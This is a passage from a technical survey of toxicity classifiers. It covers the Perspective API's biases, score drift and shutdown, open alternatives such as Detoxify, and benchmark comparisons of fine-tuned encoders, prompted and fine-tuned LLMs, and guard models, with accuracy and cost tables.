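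Developers also used Perspective to filter training data, by scoring text and removing what it flagged. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used the tool to evaluate their models and reduce harmful training data. She warned that it was easy to remove too much. Abuse often appears in discussions of groups such as gay people or Muslims, so strict filtering can leave a model unable to talk about them.

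Hartmann and colleagues object mainly to using Perspective both to filter training text and to evaluate the resulting model. Suppose that Perspective gives harmless African American English high toxicity scores. Filtering then removes much of that dialect from the training text, and the model learns to write less of it. When the developer scores the model's output with Perspective, toxicity falls, partly because the output contains less of the harmless language that Perspective wrongly flags. The developer sees an improvement but can't tell from the evaluation that the model now writes less of the dialect.

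The argument is logically sound, but Hartmann and colleagues did not measure the size of the effect, and they describe their evidence for it as qualitative. *Lost in Distillation* (Chvasta, Lees and colleagues, 2022), a study by Jigsaw's own staff, describes related evidence from earlier work in which researchers trained a language model to avoid toxic output. Human raters judged far fewer of the model's sentences toxic than automatic classifiers did. This is to be expected, because once training has removed most of the real toxicity, false alarms make up a larger share of what a classifier still flags. At that point, a further drop in the classifier's score may be weak evidence that toxicity has fallen. Human ratings, or a classifier trained on different labels, could show whether it has.

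### The same text, scored again

Perspective's scores can also change when Jigsaw retrains the model, which is another problem for comparisons over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and compared the results with the published scores, which dated from before September 2020. At the same threshold of 0.5, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues report this as a 49% reduction, though their counts imply 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The dataset originally had 25,000 full sentences with scores of 0.75 or more, but only 5,228 sentences still scored that high.

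The new scores may well be better, since retraining can remove false alarms, and Pozzobon and colleagues did not test either version against human labels. But mixing old and new scores in one comparison causes problems. HELM, a public Stanford benchmark that is updated as new models appear, had scored 37 language models at different times over about six months. Rescoring all the saved outputs in April 2023 changed the share of toxic outputs for 13 models and the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, although its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models' scores were so close that a small change in the classifier could move one model past many others. The least toxic models kept roughly the same positions.

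Research on reducing toxicity had the same weakness, because papers often scored their own method but copied competing methods' scores from earlier work. One method, UDDIA, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, which fell to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text months later. They also rescored the other methods, and UDDIA looked more toxic relative to them than it had in the published comparison.

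Jigsaw announced some updates to the Perspective API in an online group but told users it could not announce all of them. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the text their models generate, record the date of scoring, and rescore everything they compare. They also suggest that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model, since any change in those scores would show that the API had been updated.

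### Why researchers kept using it

Perspective had advantages over the alternatives. It was free, answered within a fraction of a second and eventually covered 18 languages, so a researcher with no budget could score millions of posts. It also did better than the academic models on the random tweets in HateDay, though its results were poor in absolute terms. Researchers had a reason to keep using it even after its faults were known, because switching tools would have made new results harder to compare with old ones.

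Jigsaw also published much more about its classifier than most companies do, including training datasets, model descriptions and unfavorable test results. Examples include Dixon and colleagues' work on identity terms and *Lost in Distillation*, in which Chvasta and colleagues trained a small, fast convolutional network to imitate a large BERT model. On Civil Comments, the small network's AUC was slightly higher than BERT's. On HateCheck, its AUC was only 0.664, compared with 0.831 for BERT, and it was also more likely to give high scores to harmless comments that mentioned certain groups. A company that tested only on Civil Comments could have replaced BERT without noticing these problems.

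Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's failures are well documented partly because Jigsaw supplied the material for finding them, and that closed competitors may be no better. However, Jigsaw did not publish who its annotators were or let users request an older version of a model. Outsiders could therefore measure a bias, such as higher scores for German text, but could not find its cause.

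### The closure and what remains

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives two reasons for ending the service: demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen as AI capabilities have evolved, and Jigsaw wants to work on new challenges. The notice includes no usage figures. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026 and is not helping users move to another service. A reply on the support forum of Discourse, a forum software company, pointed users to moderation with large language models.

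Replacing Perspective is harder for researchers than for websites, which can choose a new tool and set a new threshold. Researchers will no longer be able to use Perspective for Pozzobon and colleagues' remedy of rescoring old and new text together. To compare a model from 2027 with one from 2022, they will have to score the output of both with a different classifier, which is possible only if someone saved the older output.

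Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues sent Perspective the texts of 77 public datasets, including Civil Comments, RealToxicityPrompts, HateCheck and HatEval, and archived its scores for 5.9 million of about 6.2 million records. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective does not support. The archive contains six scores per text and the time of each request, but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets. Researchers can use it to compare Perspective directly with any future classifier on the same texts, but not to score new text or to find out what scores an earlier version of Perspective would have given. Hartmann and colleagues have also asked Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines.

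The most widely used open alternative is *Detoxify*, by Hanu and Thewlis of the company Unitary. Anyone can download its encoders, which were fine-tuned on the data from Jigsaw's three Kaggle competitions. The table compares their scores, out of 100, with those of the best competition entries, which combined several models. The scores are AUCs except in the second row, which uses the 2019 competition's combined measure of accuracy and bias.

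| Model | Based on | Training comments | Score | Best Kaggle entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | BERT-base | Wikipedia | 98.64 | 98.86 |
| Unbiased | RoBERTa-base | Wikipedia and Civil Comments | 93.74 | 94.73 |
| Multilingual | XLM-RoBERTa-base | the same, with translations | 92.11 | 95.36 |

A downloaded model changes only if its user replaces it. This solves the problem that Pozzobon and colleagues found, as long as papers state which version they used. Hanu and Thewlis still maintain the software, and in October 2026 they added settings for training a ModernBERT version.

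Detoxify covers only seven languages, however, and Hanu and Thewlis warn that it is likely to label comments with swearing toxic, even when the writer is joking or talking about themselves. They intend it for research and for helping moderators find harmful content faster. It was also trained on Jigsaw's labels, so it probably shares some of Perspective's errors. A developer who filtered training text with Perspective and then graded the model with Detoxify would be relying on Jigsaw's labels for both steps, and a low toxicity score would still be weak evidence that the filtering had done no damage.

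## Fine-tuned encoders beside large language models, 2023 to 2026

Since about 2023, a site that wants a toxicity classifier has been able to describe the task to a large language model (LLM), a generative model such as GPT-4 or Llama, instead of fine-tuning BERT or RoBERTa. In most published comparisons, LLMs given only instructions score below an encoder fine-tuned on the same dataset. Fine-tuned LLMs do about as well as fine-tuned encoders or somewhat better, depending partly on how well the researchers trained the encoders. The strongest reason to use an LLM is that a site can change its rules by editing the instructions, and the main drawback is that LLMs are slower.

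### Three ways to classify with an LLM

An LLM reads text from left to right and computes a probability for every possible next token. To classify a comment, a program adds an instruction such as "Is this comment hateful? Answer yes or no." It can then compare the probabilities of the two permitted answers:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.15, the score is 0.8. Many studies keep only the word the model writes, which leaves no threshold to adjust.

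The program can also put labelled examples in the prompt, a method called in-context learning. The examples affect only the answer to that prompt and don't change the model's weights. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, gave the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 a prompt with 128 randomly chosen examples. The model reached an F1 of 97.1% on 1,000 comments selected from the Jigsaw data, half of them toxic.

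The third way is to fine-tune the LLM on labelled comments, as one would an encoder. Adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of memory, so researchers usually freeze them and train a small addition, a method called LoRA. For a table of weights W, the model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two thin tables of new weights. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while B and A with a width of 8 have 65,536 between them. This makes training cheaper, but every classification still runs the whole model.

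| Method | Labelled comments needed | How to change the definition | Work per comment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned encoder | usually thousands | relabel and retrain | one pass through a small model |
| LLM, instruction only | none | edit the instruction | a large model reads the instruction and comment |
| LLM, examples in the prompt | a few to over 100 | change the examples | the same, with a longer input |
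| Fine-tuned LLM | hundreds or thousands | relabel and retrain | a large model reads the comment |

The "none" in the table applies only to running the classifier. A site still needs its own labelled comments to measure how often the LLM is wrong.

### Guard models and written policies

Guard models are LLMs fine-tuned for moderation. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) traces the approach to Llama Guard, which Meta made by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on examples in six categories of harm. Llama Guard takes a written policy and the text to classify, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Google's ShieldGemma applies safety training to the Gemma models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy written by the developer using it. OpenAI's older moderation classifier has a fixed list of categories, including hate, harassment, violence and self-harm.

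A written policy could resolve some of the conflicting definitions that lower encoders' scores on new data. For instance, HateDay and HateCheck treat attacks on political groups differently. An encoder trained on one definition needs new labels to learn the other, while a guard model in principle needs only one more sentence in its policy.

The evidence that models follow such changes is encouraging but limited. Zhang and colleagues report that a single example or definition from a user can make an LLM block a new category or stop blocking an old one. Their categories were toxicity, spam and negative sentiment, which are much easier to tell apart than political hate and political criticism. Stepanov and Smechov note that a guard model may need further fine-tuning when its categories change.

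Encoders can also accept new categories to some extent. Opir, a family of encoders from the companies Knowledgator and Wordcab, takes the text and a list of label names as input. It computes a vector for the text and one for each label, then scores how well each label matches the text. A user can add a label without retraining the model, but a short label contains much less detail than a page of policy.

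### Prompted LLMs against fine-tuned encoders

Singh, Bhattacharjee and Chakraborty (2025) argue in *Rethinking Hate Speech Detection on Social Media* that LLMs now surpass BERT-type models. They tested both on two English datasets, HateXplain and ImplicitHate, and on IndoHateMix, their own set of 11,725 posts from the Indian platform Koo, many of which mix Hindi and English. The encoders were mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives accuracy, and its first row is calculated from the class sizes.

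| Model | HateXplain | ImplicitHate | IndoHateMix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every post labelled non-hateful | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instruction only | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| mBERT, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Given only an instruction, GPT-4o-mini scored below mBERT on ImplicitHate and well below it on HateXplain. On the mixed-language posts, its accuracy was slightly higher than mBERT's, but its reported F1 was lower (0.72 against 0.77).

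It made opposite kinds of errors on different datasets. The published averages imply that on HateXplain it caught more than 90% of the hateful posts but also flagged nearly half of the normal ones. On IndoHateMix, it caught only about half of the hateful posts and flagged about 8% of the rest. It received the same instruction both times, with no definition of hate. IndoHateMix's annotators counted some harsh criticism of politicians as hate speech, which a model could hardly guess from the word "hate". HateXplain's annotators labelled some derogatory posts as normal. A fine-tuned model learns these labelling habits, so part of its advantage comes from matching a dataset's labels rather than from recognizing hate better.

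A prompted LLM came much closer in a study of chat from the video game Dota 2. In *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 2,613 messages and tested it on 654 others. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on only 100 messages to save money. They also trained a support vector machine on sentence embeddings of Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. The shares in the middle columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

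| Classifier | Toxic messages caught | Clean messages flagged | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned on game chat | 92% | 4% | 0.936 |
| GPT-4, instruction only | 91% | 9% | 0.866 |
| GPT-4, five examples | 78% | 15% | 0.746 |
| Support vector machine, trained on Jigsaw | 61% | 3% | 0.741 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction only | 84% | 24% | 0.720 |
| GPT-3.5, five examples | 94% | 46% | 0.645 |

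Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen conclude that DistilBERT beat GPT-4, but the gap in F1 comes partly from the test sets. About 45% of DistilBERT's test messages were toxic, compared with 32% of GPT-4's, and precision rises with the share of toxic messages. With 45% toxic messages, GPT-4's error rates would give an F1 of about 0.90. The remaining difference is small for a sample of 100 messages, on which GPT-4 made nine mistakes. DistilBERT had also been trained on messages from the same game, while GPT-4's prompt included none.

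### Fine-tuned LLMs against fine-tuned encoders

When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the LLMs too, all four open models they tried beat both encoders on all three datasets. They also report that Llama 3.1 trained on a tenth of the data outperformed mBERT trained on all of it. If this held generally, it would be a large practical advantage, because labelling is expensive. With LoRA, they adjusted about 4 million of Llama's parameters, compared with mBERT's 179 million.

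Their encoders were weak baselines, however. XLM-RoBERTa's 0.65 on ImplicitHate is only three points better than labelling everything harmless. Singh and colleagues trained both encoders with a batch size of two, whereas BERT's developers recommend 16 or 32. They also tested only multilingual encoders on the two English datasets. IndoHateMix supports their argument better, since a model trained on a lot of informal mixed-language text should have an advantage there. Even so, the dataset includes up to 300 posts from each account, and the paper does not describe keeping accounts separate between training and test data.

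Nge, Su and colleagues (2026) found almost no gap between English encoders and large language models in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*. They trained six models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, on the same data. The table shows macro-F1 on two datasets and on a merged set of about 54,700 texts.

| Model | Gab and Reddit | Stormfront forum | Merged |
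| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted word counts | 0.874 | 0.558 | 0.777 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.842 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| DistilBERT | 0.900 | 0.772 | 0.836 |
| RoBERTa | 0.902 | 0.811 | 0.856 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.903 | 0.802 | 0.857 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.912 | 0.815 | 0.863 |

On the merged set, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.007 higher than RoBERTa but has about 160 times as many parameters. The difference in accuracy was also 0.007, or about 38 of some 5,500 test texts, and was measured with a single random seed. Gemma, with seven billion parameters, scored below all three encoders.

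RoBERTa had a higher AUC than gpt-oss-20b on the merged set, 0.918 against 0.858, but this is not good evidence that it ranks texts better. On the Gab and Reddit data, gpt-oss-20b's AUC of 0.911 is what one would get by scoring its yes-or-no answers as 1 and 0, and the same is nearly true on Stormfront. A fair comparison would use the probabilities gpt-oss-20b assigns to those answers.

Two other results of the study look unreliable. On a third dataset, some AUCs were worse than chance, including the word-count model's 0.312, which suggests a fault in the labels or the evaluation. Nge and colleagues also report that adding altered copies of training texts raised the word-count model's accuracy on Stormfront from 89.7% to 98.2%. Its accuracy and macro-F1 became exactly equal on all four datasets. This happens when both classes are the same size, but only about 11% of the Stormfront sentences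 are hateful. They probably tested the model on data that included the altered copies, an error similar to the copying error in Agrawal and Awekar's work.

Mon Gomis, Fenollosa Arguedas and Lecumberri Arteta (2025) compared smaller models in *From BERT to Owen*. A fine-tuned Qwen with half a billion parameters slightly outperformed DistilBERT and a RoBERTa pretrained on tweets. This is weak evidence, because they balanced the two classes by copying and removing texts before they split the data, which may have caused the same kind of leak. They also describe the source dataset as 82% hateful, which would be unusually high for a collection from many sources, so the two class counts may be swapped. Such a mistake would matter less than the copying, because they balanced the classes anyway.

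### One model for 36 datasets

The broadest comparison is by Edman and colleagues, who turned 36 English datasets into about 650,000 questions and answers and fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 on all of them. They tested it on 17 tasks from nine datasets. In some tasks, the model only decides whether a text is hateful or offensive. In others, it identifies a category or a target, and in two it rewrites a text or finds the toxic words in it. The middle column gives their averages, and the last column gives an average calculated for the five yes-or-no tasks.

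| Model | All 17 tasks | Five yes-or-no tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, instruction only | 50.4 | 67.4 |
| GPT5-mini, instruction only | 55.3 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained without the tested dataset | 56.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained only on the tested dataset | 68.0 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on everything | 70.3 | 78.2 |
| 32-billion-parameter model, trained on everything | 71.7 | 79.8 |
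| Best published system for each task | 68.5 | 80.3 |

Overall, the fine-tuned LLMs lead across the 17 tasks. On whether a text is abusive, the best published systems still score slightly higher than even the larger model. Three of those five systems are encoders and two are larger LLMs. The comparison favors the published systems because each score is the best of many attempts and some come from several models combined, whereas Edman and colleagues use one model for every task.

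Encoders hold the best published score on 13 of the 17 tasks. On these 13, the four-billion-parameter model averages 70.6 and the encoders 66.0, but without three of the tasks, the encoders lead by 0.7 points. One of the three is the Jigsaw data, where the published BERT system scored 62.5 and the LLM 80.7. Van Aken and colleagues reported 78.3 for a recurrent network on the same collection in 2018. They used a different split, but their result suggests that an encoder can score well above 62.5.

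GPT5-mini's low average across all 17 tasks also needs careful interpretation. It did worst where the labels follow a dataset's own scheme, such as sorting sexist posts into narrow subtypes, and the instructions did not include the annotators' guidelines. On the yes-or-no tasks, it was about six points behind the best systems, compared with 13 across all tasks. It is also a small model, and the other studies tested older or smaller ones. None of these studies measures how well the strongest general models of late 2026 follow a carefully written policy, so they do not establish whether fine-tuned encoders or large language models perform better now.

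### Datasets the model has not seen

Most of the gain from fine-tuning disappears on a new dataset. Edman and colleagues found that training Qwen3 on all the datasets raised its average score by 19.9 points over using the instruction alone. When they left out the tested dataset's training examples, the gain was only 6.0 points, and performance fell on six of the 17 tasks. About 70% of the gain therefore depended on having labeled examples from the tested dataset. On the yes-or-no tasks, the model trained only on other datasets scored slightly below GPT5-mini, which had no task-specific training.

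This drop resembles BERT's in cross-dataset tests, though the setups differ too much to compare the sizes of the drops. Edman and colleagues did not train an encoder on the same collection with one dataset left out, so their experiment does not show that LLMs generalise better than encoders. Singh and colleagues offer more direct evidence. When they trained on HateXplain and tested on all three datasets, Llama's accuracy was on average 12% higher than mBERT's in relative terms. That average includes HateXplain itself, and the encoder was again multilingual and had the same doubtful training settings.

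English fine-tuning can also harm performance in other languages. Edman and colleagues' fully trained model did worse than the same model without fine-tuning on classification in other languages and on the multilingual version of HateCheck, with especially poor results on slurs. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset performed comparably on classification and generally did better on HateCheck.

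An LLM may already have been trained on a dataset that appears new to it. Public benchmarks such as Jigsaw's and HatEval have been online for years, and their comments and labels may be in the web text used to train the LLM. Edman and colleagues name this as a possible influence on their results. The problem is much less likely with the original BERT encoders, which were pretrained on books and Wikipedia articles. A cleaner test would use posts written and labelled after the LLM's training ended.

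Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3 on a combined task of finding toxicity, spam and negative sentiment. With 48 examples, it scored 88.7% on the benchmarks but 79.5% on new posts they collected from the social network Mastodon. When the examples came from Mastodon instead, each with a reason for its label, the score on the new posts rose to 87.5%. This suggests that much of the drop came from a mismatch between the examples and the new posts, rather than from memorised test data.

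### Sensitivity to examples and wording

Examples in the prompt do not reliably help. In the Dota 2 study, five fixed examples lowered F1 for both GPT models. With the examples, GPT-3.5 flagged 61 of the 100 messages instead of 43, and many of its false alarms were gaming terms or criticism of how someone played. GPT-4 flagged 35 messages with the same examples, so the two models disagreed on at least 26. A site that replaced one model with the other could change its moderation considerably without changing its policy.

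GPT-4 did better with examples chosen to suit each message than with fixed ones, but it did best with none. When Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen retrieved the five most similar labelled messages, its F1 was 0.833, compared with 0.746 for fixed examples and 0.866 for no examples. Edman and colleagues also found no prompt with examples that performed as well as the instruction alone. In Mon Gomis and colleagues' study, however, eight examples raised the F1 of the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model by 0.15 to 0.20. Zhang and colleagues got good results with many more examples than most of these studies used.

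Small changes to the answer format also matter. Edman and colleagues got much better results when the model answered with a letter for each category instead of the category's name. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, often failed to write "yes" or "no" even after fine-tuning, and averaged 29.4. An encoder cannot fail this way because its final layer outputs only a score for each class.

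### Newer encoders and generated training examples

Encoders have also improved since BERT. *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) compared four encoders on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, using half of the training labels. The four include ModernBERT, a 2024 update of BERT's design, and DeBERTa-v3, which was pretrained to spot words that another network had replaced. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over five runs.

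| Encoder | Real examples only | With generated examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 74.8 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 76.9 | 77.9 |
| ModernBERT | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 78.6 | 80.2 |

DeBERTa-v3 scores 3.8 points higher than BERT, and ModernBERT scores less than a point higher than RoBERTa. As with earlier results on these tweets, the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would classify posts by other authors.

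ToxiGAN generates abusive training examples with one small LSTM per class. A second network learns to tell real texts from generated ones, and its feedback makes the LSTMs' output more realistic. The LSTMs are also trained to produce texts unlike the harmless ones an LLM supplies. Li and colleagues chose this design because safety training makes many LLMs less likely to write abuse. On HateXplain, BERT's macro-F1 rose from 41.6 to 42.8 with ToxiGAN's examples but fell to 37.0 with examples requested from GPT-4.1.

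ToxiGAN raised BERT's average macro-F1 over four datasets from 53.2 to 55.2 and RoBERTa's from 55.2 to 57.3. But on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, translating the training tweets into German and back gave BERT a higher score (78.4) than ToxiGAN did (77.7).

### The cost of a million comments

Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen estimate that scoring a million messages costs about $5 with DistilBERT and $1,400 with GPT-4. The DistilBERT figure is plausible, because at ten messages a second on an ordinary processor the job takes 28 hours, which works out to about 18 cents an hour. The GPT-4 figure is harder to accept, because they give the same price for GPT-3.5, a much cheaper model. They also give a slightly lower price for prompts with five examples, although those prompts are longer and OpenAI charges by the token.

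A more general estimate starts from the number of tokens:

cost = comments × tokens per comment × price per token

Classifying a million comments with a large language model takes 150 million input tokens if each prompt contains a 50-token comment and 100 tokens of instructions. That costs $15 at a hypothetical price of $0.10 per million tokens, or $300 at $2. The one-word answers add little. Adding 128 examples of 50 tokens each to every prompt would multiply the cost by more than 40, unless the provider discounts the repeated text.

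When a site runs its own models, speed determines the cost. Stepanov and Smechov measured how many 64-token texts several guard models could process per second. They also tested how well the models detect toxicity in ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot. Times are calculated from the speeds.

| Model | Type | Texts per second | Time for a million | ToxicChat macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
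| Opir-edge | small encoder | 1,025 | 16 minutes | 0.426 |
| Opir-multitask-large | encoder | 354 | 47 minutes | 0.833 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | LLM | 96 | 2.9 hours | 0.811 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | LLM | 76 | 3.7 hours | 0.798 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | LLM | 72 | 3.9 hours | 0.852 |
| WildGuard | LLM | 32 | 8.8 hours | 0.813 |

The larger Opir encoder was about five times as fast as Nemotron, the most accurate guard model on this test, but scored 0.02 lower. If a suitable machine rents for $2 an hour, classifying a million texts costs about $1.60 with that encoder, $7.70 with Nemotron and $17.50 with WildGuard. The smallest encoder is faster still, but its makers trained it only to separate safe from unsafe text, and it is nearly useless for detecting toxicity.

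Opir's developers reported these results without stating the hardware they used. Opir's speed advantage also depends on text length. At 1,024 tokens, Nemotron processed 62 texts a second and the larger Opir encoder 51, although the encoder responded to a single request about four times as fast. In Stepanov and Smechov's own measurements, only the smallest of the four Opir models responded at least ten times as fast as Nemotron, although they write that all four do.

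For a small forum, a difference of a few dollars per million comments hardly matters, and an LLM saves the work of labelling thousands of comments. The cost difference matters more for a large service. At these speeds, the 500 million daily requests that Perspective once handled would need about 17 machines with the larger Opir encoder and 81 with Nemotron. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen put the response-time limit for live game chat at about 100 milliseconds. DistilBERT took about that long, and GPT-4 took 1.1 seconds.

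The hybrid system that Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen propose works much like Gazzetta's, except that uncertain messages go to an LLM before they go to a person. If the larger Opir encoder scored a million texts and passed 10% of them to Nemotron, the job would take about 70 minutes instead of 3.9 hours. They did not test the combined system, and how much accuracy it would preserve depends on whether the encoder gives uncertain scores to the texts it misclassifies. They estimate that a first classifier with 81% accuracy could settle about 80,000 of 100,000 messages and leave 20,000 for people. However, a classifier with 81% accuracy cannot necessarily decide 81% of the messages safely on its own, because its confident mistakes would never reach the LLM or a moderator.
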